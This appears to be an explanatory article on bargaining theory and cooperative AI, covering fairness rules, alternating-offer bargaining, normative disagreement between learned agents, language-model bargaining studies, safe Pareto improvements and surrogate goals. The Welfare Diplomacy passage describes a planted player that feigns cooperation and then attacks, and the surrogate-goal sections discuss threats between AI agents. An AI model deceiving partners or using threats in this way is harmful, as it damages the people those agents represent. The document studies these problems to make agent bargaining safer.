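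The proof expands the feasible set, whereas Nash's proof shrinks it. Choose units so that each player's best payoff is 1, and call the efficient outcome with equal payoffs $(x, x)$. The set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(x, x)$ is symmetric, so the players choose $(x, x)$ there. Expanding it to the full feasible set leaves both best payoffs unchanged, so neither player can lose, and since $(x, x)$ is efficient, neither can gain.

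No rule can satisfy both sets of axioms. Nash's four require the outcome (0.75, 0.75) in $S$ and (1, 0.7) in $T$, but monotonicity then requires player 2 to get at least 0.75 in $T$.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has its own awkward case, in which a player loses because options that neither player was going to use are removed. Suppose we remove from $T$ every outcome that gives player 2 more than 0.77, the payoff player 2 was going to receive under this rule. The agreed outcome is still available, and Nash's rule still selects (1, 0.7). But player 2's best possible payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.77, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects about (0.94, 0.72), which lowers player 2's payoff from 0.77 to about 0.72.

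The same example also shows a limit to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's monotonicity. Restoring the removed outcomes lowers player 1's payoff from 0.94 to 0.77. Stastny and colleagues credit the rule with a broader property, that raising the payoffs of any outcome never makes anyone worse off. The example contradicts this, because restoring the outcomes amounts to raising player 2's payoff at a single corner.

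Which axiom is more convincing depends on what a player's best possible payoff should entitle them to. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) sets out one argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is that players measure concessions relative to the best payoff they could have hoped for and keep bargaining until their relative concessions are equal. But a player who never had a realistic chance of that payoff might not deserve compensation for giving it up. In $T$, moving from equal payoffs to Nash's outcome raises player 1's payoff by about 30 percent and lowers player 2's by about 9 percent. An arbitrator could reasonably find that exchange worthwhile, but player 2 could just as reasonably ask why better options should lead to a lower payoff.

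### How far apart the two rules can be

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calculated how far apart the outcomes selected by two rules can be when both players get 0 if they disagree and each player's best payoff is 1. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the maximum distance is about 0.37, which occurs in the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Nash's rule selects (0.5, 1), which gives player 2 their best payoff, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each player two thirds. In Steinerberger's reading, Nash's rule perhaps gives too much weight to player 2's advantage, and Kalai–Smorodinsky ignores it.

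The two rules can also differ when players are dividing money. If both players value each dollar equally, both rules split the money evenly. Garrido-Merchán works out a case in which one player's utility is the amount received and the other's is the square root of the amount, which makes the second player risk-averse. Nash's rule then gives the first player 66.7 percent of the money, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives 61.8 percent. The risk-averse player does worse under both rules, which, as Kıbrıs explains, gives players a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than they are.

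With three or more players, giving everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain can be inefficient. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example with disagreement at (0, 0, 0) in which the best available outcomes are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Players 2 and 3 can never both get more than a half, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (½, ½, ½). A coin toss between the two outcomes gives (1, ½, ½), which helps player 1 and harms nobody, so an agent that insisted on equal fractions would refuse a Pareto improvement.

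### Equal gains and the largest total

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the egalitarian rule, which gives every player the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. The rule's main attraction is *strong monotonicity*, meaning that no player loses when the feasible set expands in any way. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it avoids both awkward results above. In $T$ it gives each player 0.77, with or without the outcomes that neither player was going to use.

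This rule gives up scale invariance. If we multiply player 2's payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky by 3, the rule selects Bach 80 percent of the time, because that makes the players' gains equal. In the original units it always selects Stravinsky, even though the players' preferences are the same. The rule makes sense only if the payoffs measure something comparable between players, such as money or hours saved.

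Equal gains can be inefficient as well. Suppose player 2 can get at most 1, and player 1 can get up to 2 without reducing player 2's payoff. Equal gains give (1, 1), but the players could have (2, 1). The egalitarian rule alone guarantees only that no other outcome is better for every player, so Stastny and colleagues add efficiency as a separate requirement.

The utilitarian rule selects the outcome with the largest total payoff. Like the egalitarian rule, it satisfies independence but needs the players' payoffs to be in comparable units. It isn't monotonic, and in $T$ it selects (1, 0.7), as Nash's rule does. It also ignores the disagreement point. If player 2 could get 1.2 by staying at home, the rule would still select Bach, which gives player 2 only 1, so player 2 would do better to refuse. Restricting the rule to outcomes that no player would refuse corrects this.

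*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) defends adding up payoffs with an argument about lotteries. An arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule and Kalai–Smorodinsky both recommend tossing a coin, which they rank strictly above giving the item to either person. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its results, so the coin toss cannot be better than both results. An arbitrator who follows either rule is irrational by this standard. Bach or Stravinsky has the same structure, since each concert has a product of 4 and the coin toss has a product of 4.5.

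Peitler argues that the coin toss may appeal to people for reasons other than the fairness of giving both sides a chance. People may value being treated equally, a coin is a natural way to break ties, and it protects against a biased arbitrator. None of these is a reason to prefer a secret coin toss by an unbiased arbitrator. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that it decides clearly for one side in more than 94.5 percent of cases. That figure is weak support, because a legal claim, unlike a preference for Bach, can be right or wrong.

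Peitler's preferred rule, *relative utilitarianism*, rescales each player's payoffs so that disagreement is worth 0 and the player's best outcome is worth 1, then maximizes the total. This restores scale invariance, but in Bach or Stravinsky the rescaled total is 1.5 at every efficient outcome, so the rule does not single one out. A slight change in the set of possible payoffs can also drastically change the rule's result. In a set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), every efficient outcome has a total of 1. Steinerberger adds a corner such as (1, 0.01), whose total of 1.01 is now the largest. The rule then gives player 1 their best payoff and player 2 almost nothing, while Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky stay close to an even split.

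### The disagreement point and threats

Three of the four rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a player's fallback affects the agreement even if nobody uses it. Suppose player 1 in Bach or Stravinsky would get 1 rather than 0 if the players failed to agree. The efficient outcomes and the utilitarian choice among them stay the same, but player 1's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5 under Nash's rule, from 3 to 3.14 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and from 2 to 2.67 under the egalitarian rule.

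Players may therefore compete over the disagreement point before they bargain. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations where players can make threats. Each player first commits to an action to take if negotiations fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point.

When two people who care only about money divide 100 dollars, Nash's rule gives player 1

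$$u_1 = \frac{100 + d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

With no threats, each gets 50. If player 1 can commit to an action that would cost player 1 ten dollars and player 2 thirty, the disagreement point moves to (−10, −30), and the agreement becomes 60 for player 1 and 40 for player 2. The split depends only on the difference between $d_1$ and $d_2$, so a threat is profitable if it hurts the other side more than the player making it. The commitment has to be binding, since player 1 would otherwise have no reason to carry out a costly threat after negotiations failed.

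Both (50, 50) and (60, 40) are efficient, so a test based only on outcomes cannot detect the threat. Once the threat has moved the disagreement point, the split that gives player 2 40 dollars is a Pareto improvement over disagreement.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

The axioms describe an agreement but not how the players would reach it. Nash's 1953 paper also modeled the negotiation. The players state their demands at the same time, and they receive what they demanded if the demands are compatible and their disagreement payoffs if not. With 100 dollars to divide, any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, so this game alone does not determine the split. Nash added some uncertainty about which demands are compatible and showed that, as the uncertainty disappears, the equilibrium approaches the outcome with the largest product of gains.

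In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) instead had two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next one. In the version with discounting, each rejection multiplies the value of any later agreement by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Rubinstein looked for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is the best choice at every stage of the game, so no plan relies on a threat the player would not want to carry out.

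Suppose that whoever proposes gets a share $x$. A responder who rejects will be the next proposer and get $x$ one round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now. The proposer has to offer at least that much and has no reason to offer more, so $1 - x = \delta x$ and

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + \delta}.$$

The responder accepts the first offer, so no value is lost to delay. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the proposer gets two thirds. If it is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 percent, and as $\delta$ approaches 1 the split approaches one half each, which is Nash's outcome for two players who value the pie equally. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved the general result in 1986, as Kıbrıs recounts. If $\delta$ is 0, a rejection destroys the whole pie, so the proposer takes everything, which is also the theoretical prediction for selfish players in the ultimatum game.

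Players who differ in patience get different shares. With discount factors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, player 1 receives $(1 - \delta_2)/(1 - \delta_1\delta_2)$ when proposing first. If player 1 keeps 95 percent of the value after each delay and player 2 keeps 90 percent, player 1 gets about 69 percent. The advantage of patience remains as the rounds get shorter. If player 2 discounts the future at twice player 1's rate, player 1's share approaches two thirds. A weighted version of Nash's rule, which raises each player's gain to a power that represents bargaining strength, gives the same result.

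Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed amount per round of delay, which can make the split even more unequal. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie, even if the difference is tiny. The agreement is immediate and efficient, as in the discounting version.

Rubinstein's model is evidence that Nash's rule can emerge from ordinary self-interested bargaining, but the result depends on the procedure. Anbarci and Boyd (2008), in *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, altered the game of simultaneous demands and found that the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome was the most robust equilibrium. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players of Rubinstein's game earn payoffs from a second game until they agreed, and found that this could produce several equilibria.

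### Demanding 50 percent and demanding 80 percent

Suppose two agents each divide 100 dollars with a partner who accepts whatever they ask for. One demands 50 dollars and the other demands 80. Both outcomes are efficient and better for both sides than getting nothing, so the outcome, acceptance and search tests do not distinguish the agents. A different partner might refuse the demand for 80 dollars, and two agents following different rules might not reach an agreement. But as long as both demands succeed, the Pareto criterion gives no reason to call either agent more cooperative.

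A bargaining rule can provide one, but only together with a disagreement point. If disagreement gives both sides nothing and both value money equally, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give the demanding agent's principal 50 percent. If that principal could get 60 dollars elsewhere and the partner nothing, the surplus is only 40 dollars, and the same rules give the principal exactly 80 percent. The utilitarian rule does not single out a division in either case, because every division adds up to 100 dollars.

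## How agents that all want efficient outcomes can still fail to reach one

In the Nash demand game, two agents bargain by making simultaneous demands. If one asks for 60 of 100 dollars and the other asks for 40, the outcome is efficient, but if both ask for 60, they get nothing. Either would then have done better by asking for 40.

Suppose each agent in a large population always demands either 40 dollars or 60. A demand for 40 always succeeds, while a demand for 60 succeeds only against a partner that demands 40. The two demands therefore earn the same on average when two thirds of the population ask for 40. Random pairs then divide the money exactly in four out of nine meetings. In another four, both agents ask for 40 and leave 20 dollars unclaimed, and in the remaining one both ask for 60 and get nothing.

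An agent may refuse to lower its demand because it committed to that demand in advance, hoping that the other side would give way. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can make such commitments before they bargain. Negotiations break down if they commit to incompatible demands, such as 50 and 70 percent. An agent might also avoid learning what the other has committed to, so that the other has less reason to commit to an aggressive demand. If both do this, each must choose its commitments without knowing the other's.

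### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues introduced the term *normative disagreement* for differences over which principle should decide between mutually beneficial outcomes. They represent each principle by a welfare function, a formula that turns both players' payoffs into one number to maximize. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 might maximize the total payoff and choose Bach, while player 2 maximizes the lower payoff and chooses Stravinsky. The players then go to different concerts and get nothing, even though both aimed for an efficient outcome.

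A symmetric version of the game is easier. If Bach gives (3, 2) and Stravinsky gives (2, 3), a coin toss that both players can see gives each 2.5 on average. This maximizes the total, the lower payoff and the product, so it is optimal under all the main welfare functions.

Some asymmetric games are also easy, such as Stastny and colleagues' example with two efficient equilibria, (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function gives the same value when the players swap payoffs, so it ranks (15, 10) and (10, 15) equally. Since (10, 15) dominates (1, 11), any impartial function that respects Pareto improvements ranks the first equilibrium higher. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which does not dominate (2, 2), so impartiality does not determine which equilibrium is better. The argument also requires the two players' payoffs to be in comparable units.

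### Pairing agents that trained separately

Stastny and colleagues tested learning algorithms in four environments.

| Environment | What the players do | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Repeatedly cooperate or defect | Temptation to defect |
| Coin Game | Collect colored coins worth 1 each, but lose 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their color | Temptation to defect |
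| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Repeatedly choose a concert | Rival efficient outcomes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect some coins together, which maximizes the total but favors one player, or collect others alone | Both |

One algorithm was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which has no explicit welfare function. When a LOLA agent adjusts its behavior, it accounts for how the change will affect its partner's next learning step. The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function and learns how both players would act to maximize it. The agent plays its part in this plan and punishes a partner that departs from it. Some of these agents maximized the total payoff, and others maximized the total minus a penalty for inequality.

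The researchers compared self-play, between agents that trained together, with cross-play, between agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair using whichever of the experiment's welfare functions rated its result highest, so a pair could get the top score under either function. A score of 0 meant a failure to cooperate, and 1 meant the best possible result.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play as well. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones.

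The LOLA agents show that this problem can arise even when nobody chooses a principle. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. The evidence from the bargaining Coin Game is weaker. Most runs there learned egalitarian behavior, and the researchers classified runs as utilitarian if they were slightly closer to the largest total, but the difference was small and caused little additional failure.

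For tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game, scores also depended on which player held which principle. Pairs with different principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the principles were swapped, perhaps because each agent's principle favored its partner in the high-scoring arrangement, so neither claimed more than the other would allow.

### Agents that can change norms

The tit-for-tat agents handled disagreement badly in two ways. In Bach or Stravinsky, they had no other plan to switch to after a mismatch, though they did not treat it as defection. In the bargaining Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a partner's use of a different principle for defection and punished it.

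Stastny and colleagues therefore designed a *norm-adaptive* version, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one.

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If its partner appears to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set.
3. If its partner appears to be defecting, the agent punishes it.

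The agent checks for disagreement before defection, so it does not punish a partner merely for having another idea of fairness.

Suppose player 1 accepts two welfare functions and player 2 accepts only one of them. After each mismatch, player 1 picks again and has an even chance of matching player 2. If player 1 notices mismatches immediately, the pair loses only one round on average. Once they match, neither has a reason to pick again. Coordination failed only when the agents' sets did not overlap, since picking again could not then produce a match.

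In the bargaining Coin Game, the pair that had scored 0.12 improved to 0.69 when one agent accepted both principles, and to 0.91 when the other agent did instead or when both did.

### The price of flexibility

According to Stastny and colleagues, an agent that adds welfare functions to its set produces at least a weak Pareto improvement. This holds if its partner insists on a single principle, but it can fail if its partner is flexible too. The table shows long-run average payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, assuming two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert.

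| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When player 2 is flexible, player 1 gets 4 by insisting on Bach and only 3 by being flexible. When player 2 insists, player 1 does better by being flexible. Player 2 has the same incentives, so each wants to be the inflexible one as long as the other is flexible. Choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem, with one equilibrium that favors player 1 and another that favors player 2.

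Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, and derive a limit on how well inflexible agents can do. If each agent follows an equilibrium plan that favors itself, player 1 can't average more than 2 against player 2's Stravinsky plan. If insisting on Bach gave player 1 more than that, going to Stravinsky would not be player 1's best reply, and the Stravinsky plan would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't average more than 1. Even these maximum payoffs, (2, 1), leave one player worse off and the other no better off than if both had gone to either concert together. An agent that does better against partners with rival principles cannot be following such an equilibrium plan, so it can be exploited.

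### Whether a fixed rule can avoid the trade-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed a rule intended to avoid both breakdown and exploitation. Under this rule, an agent should accept less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than the partner would at the fair outcome.

In a four-round prisoner's dilemma, constant defection gives (8, 8) and constant cooperation gives (12, 12). A partner might offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, for payoffs of (9, 14). Both would do better than under constant defection, but if partners know that an agent accepts such offers, they have no reason to make better ones. If the agent considers (12, 12) fair and its partner considers (11, 13) fair, Yudkowsky's rule allows them to settle on (10, 11). The partner then gets less than the 12 it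 would have received by accepting the agent's idea of fairness, so it has not gained by holding out for more.

This protection reduces efficiency, because (12, 12) and (11, 13) both dominate (10, 11). An agent that accepts (10, 11) but refuses (11, 13) turns down a Pareto improvement, so it fails the acceptance test.

The rule also works less well against partners that do not respond to incentives. In an ultimatum game over 100 dollars, an agent could apply it by accepting a demand for 60 only 80 percent of the time. The proposer would then expect 48 dollars from that demand, so it would do better to propose an even split and get 50. But if the proposer always demands 60, the agent expects only 32 dollars, instead of the 40 it would get by always accepting. The rule reduces the risk of exploitation, but whether it is worthwhile depends on which partners the agent is likely to meet.

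A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the example, this gives (11, 12), which dominates (10, 11). Another commenter objected that the partner would then receive 12 however little it left for the agent, so it could harm the agent without losing anything itself. Safe Pareto improvements are instead meant to make failed bargaining less harmful without settling how to divide the gains.

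### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to include rival efficient equilibria. In standard Diplomacy, seven countries fight over territories called supply centers, and the first to control 18 wins. The game is constant-sum, so every outcome is efficient. In the new version, each country earns points every year equal to its supply centers minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is vulnerable to attack.

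The researchers proved that on a simplified board where two countries border the same unclaimed center, either country can get the center in an efficient equilibrium. They also found equilibria in which everyone disarms in the same year. Disarming earlier is usually better for every country, but the countries must coordinate to punish anyone who rearms.

Among the language models tested, GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare when copies of the same model played all seven countries. The researchers then introduced a player that behaved like the others until they had few units left or three years had passed. At that point it attacked, and near the end it disarmed again to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the rest, which kept attributing peaceful motives to it after it began attacking.

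These agents, now several generations old, were flexible enough to cooperate with each other but could not defend themselves. Copies of one model probably share ideas about who should get what, so the self-play games could not show whether independently built agents would agree on a disputed center.

### Language models since 2025

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a version of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 always chose its own favorite, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It averaged 5 points per round, when taking turns would have given both players 8.5. Yet GPT-4 could correctly predict the alternation from the fifth round onward. It coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move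 before choosing its own, so at least part of the problem was that it did not act on what it could predict.

Other models vary widely in games of this kind. By the end of the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that most of the open models it tested coordinated well when they had to answer without reasoning, nearly always on the first player's favorite option. That option also came first in the description, which may have influenced them. These efficient outcomes depended on the second player not pressing for its own favorite. When the models reasoned before answering, the second player began to do so, and coordination often declined.

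Agents can also miss an efficient outcome by demanding too little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent when they bargained with other models. Two agents that each demand 32 percent leave 36 percent unclaimed, and two that each demand 51 percent get nothing. How often a model cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it would demand.

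Shared cues can help agents coordinate without agreeing on a welfare function. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's value. If not, both lose a fifth of that value. One natural cue is which player is closer to the disk. The researchers paired two OpenAI models with recorded human choices. Both models averaged about 28.5 points themselves, but the human side averaged 32.0 with the larger model and only 18.8 with the smaller one.

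A shared norm, such as equal division, can also be inefficient. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models requested equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents' projects needed different amounts, so an unequal division could have been better for both.

Even agents that accept every Pareto improvement can fail if nobody proposes one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups and instructed each copy to maximize its group's payoff. The first representative asked for a plan, the second (the proposer) decided which plan to put forward, and the plan passed only if all three approved it. Two of the four plans would have benefited everyone, and the first representative always requested one of them. But the proposer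 offered such a plan in only 6 of 60 games, far fewer than if it had chosen at random. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, it offered one that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games. Across both sets of games, the voters approved all 37 of these offers, and the group that would have lost vetoed each of the other 83.

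## Safe Pareto improvements: gains that leave the division untouched

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. When two agents make incompatible demands, it doesn't require them to agree on a fair division, but leaves their demands unchanged and makes the clash less harmful.

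*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country has an army, and each government appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert.

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they go to war. They could also act without armies. The payoffs would then be the same, except that clashing demands would give (1, 1) instead of war. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does.

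The governments can avoid war without predicting what the commissions will decide. They tell both commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, the countries actually receive (1, 1). Each government's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor.

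### The current definition

Sauerberg and Oesterheld define these improvements by comparing two games. They first remove every strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives its player a lower payoff than some other action whatever the other players do, and repeat until none is left. Two games are *isomorphic* if we can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one are a positive affine transformation of that player's payoffs in the other.

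A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on an old one if the two are isomorphic once dominated actions are removed, no player does worse at any remaining outcome than at its counterpart in the old game, and at least one player does better at some outcome. In a simpler kind, every remaining outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every remaining outcome of the old one. A binding agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because mutual defection is the only outcome that remains in the original game.

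### Chicken with Concede

In the game of Chicken, each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer if both dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give player 2 a third action, Concede.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so we can eliminate Concede. It is still useful because it can produce a total payoff of 8, the highest in the game.

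The players use it through a *token game*. Each announces "dare" or "swerve". The announcements have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to act in the real game according to the two announcements. In this example they can also commit to pay each other.

| Announcements | Chicken | Token game | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays 3 |
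| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Play (Dare, Dare) with probability 5/12, otherwise (Swerve, Swerve) |

Every payoff $v$ has become $0.5v + 2.5$, halfway between $v$ and 5. This preserves the equilibria, including the one in which both players randomize, each daring one time in six.

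Suppose each player expects to dare while the other swerves, so each expects 5. Both would refuse a coin toss between (5, 1) and (1, 5), which would give each of them 3 on average. No agreement could give both players 5, since the total never exceeds 8. But each can still expect 5 in the token game, so neither loses by agreeing to play it. Each gains if there is any chance of being wrong, because if both dare, each gets −2 instead of −9. A player who sees a 90 percent chance of getting 5 and a 10 percent chance that both dare expects 3.6 in Chicken and 4.3 in the token game.

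The players could instead commit to (4, 4) whenever both announce "dare", but this would change how they play. Daring would then give each player a higher payoff whatever the other announced, so both would dare and get 4. A player who would have got 5 in the original game would be worse off, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

### When such improvements exist

If an outcome is already efficient, nobody can gain without someone else losing, so a safe improvement must leave its payoffs unchanged. A positive affine transformation is a straight line, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged for a player, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both matched outcomes are efficient and each player's payoff differs between them, so a token game without payments cannot improve on the original game.

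Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out what further kinds of commitment make possible. One is burning utility, where players destroy some of their own payoff after certain announcements. This can help because an action that raises one player's payoff may also raise the other's, and burning the other player's gain keeps the games isomorphic. In two-player games, a safe improvement with burning exists if no outcome left after removing dominated actions is efficient in the full game. One also exists if exactly one remaining payoff combination is efficient, that combination gives some player their highest remaining payoff, and that player has at least one other possible payoff. If token games without burning offer no improvement, burning can help only one of the two players.

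Payments make more safe Pareto improvements possible, assuming players can transfer utility without loss or limit. An improvement always exists if no remaining outcome has the largest total payoff in the full game. If at least one does, an improvement requires a player who gets the same payoff at every such outcome. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest among all remaining outcomes, and the player must get a different payoff in at least one of them.

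Player 1 meets these conditions in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where Bach alone has the largest total payoff, 5, and it also gives player 1 their highest payoff, 4. The best safe improvement leaves Bach at (4, 1), raises player 1's payoff by changing Stravinsky from (2, 2) to (3, 2) and a mismatch from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and gives player 2 no gain at any outcome.

In a third method, the players sell the risk of conflict to an outsider. In Chicken without Concede, a crash has a total payoff of −18 and every other outcome has a total of 6. The players commit to avoid the crash in the real game and sell a security that pays its holder 24 if both announce "dare". If both do, payments between the players leave each with −9, as in the original game, plus a share of the sale price. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds. The players gain the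 sale price whatever happens, while the buyer makes an ordinary bet. The method works in nearly every game whose total payoff varies, but the players must not learn the price before they play or make earlier commitments that raise it.

To see how common safe improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games in which each player can gain |
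|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the increase from payments comes from games like Bach or Stravinsky, where only one player can benefit. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often real conflicts allow such improvements.

### Surrogate goals

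A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the history in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob is unharmed. To give Alice a reason to switch, the agent can treat a threat to burn slightly less money as equal to the advertising threat.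 This is difficult because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually do not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce this behavior in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to burning threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. They tested four methods:

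- a single prompt explaining the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a separate context that does not mention surrogate goals;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

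Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was about 9 points for fine-tuned models and over 10 for the single prompt when models answered without reasoning first.

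The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment also tested only the targets of threats, so it is not evidence that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

### Renegotiation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* contains a default way of bargaining. If the other program also renegotiates and the two defaults would produce an inefficient outcome, each program proposes an improvement. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

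In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of (3, 1), the second gives (1, 3), and the third gives (1, 1). If the assistants fail to agree, both principals get nothing. Each assistant can insist on its own principal's favorite slot and still agree to fall back on the third.

The proposals may not match, because the players may prefer different safe improvements. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two parties who would rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war, but one accepts only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only even odds.

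DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single proposal, and this set can depend on the other program. They prove that, under certain conditions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee everyone their *Pareto meet minimum*, the least that player gets at any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this is (1, 1). In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with lotteries, it is (2, 1), which the players can reach by going to each concert together a third of the time and missing each other otherwise. This is much better than always missing each other, but still well short of the frontier.

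The guarantee stops there because a more generous fallback might reward the other player for holding out. This fallback does not, since it never gives that player more than they would have got by conceding everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under some beliefs consistent with their conditions, players get no more than this minimum.

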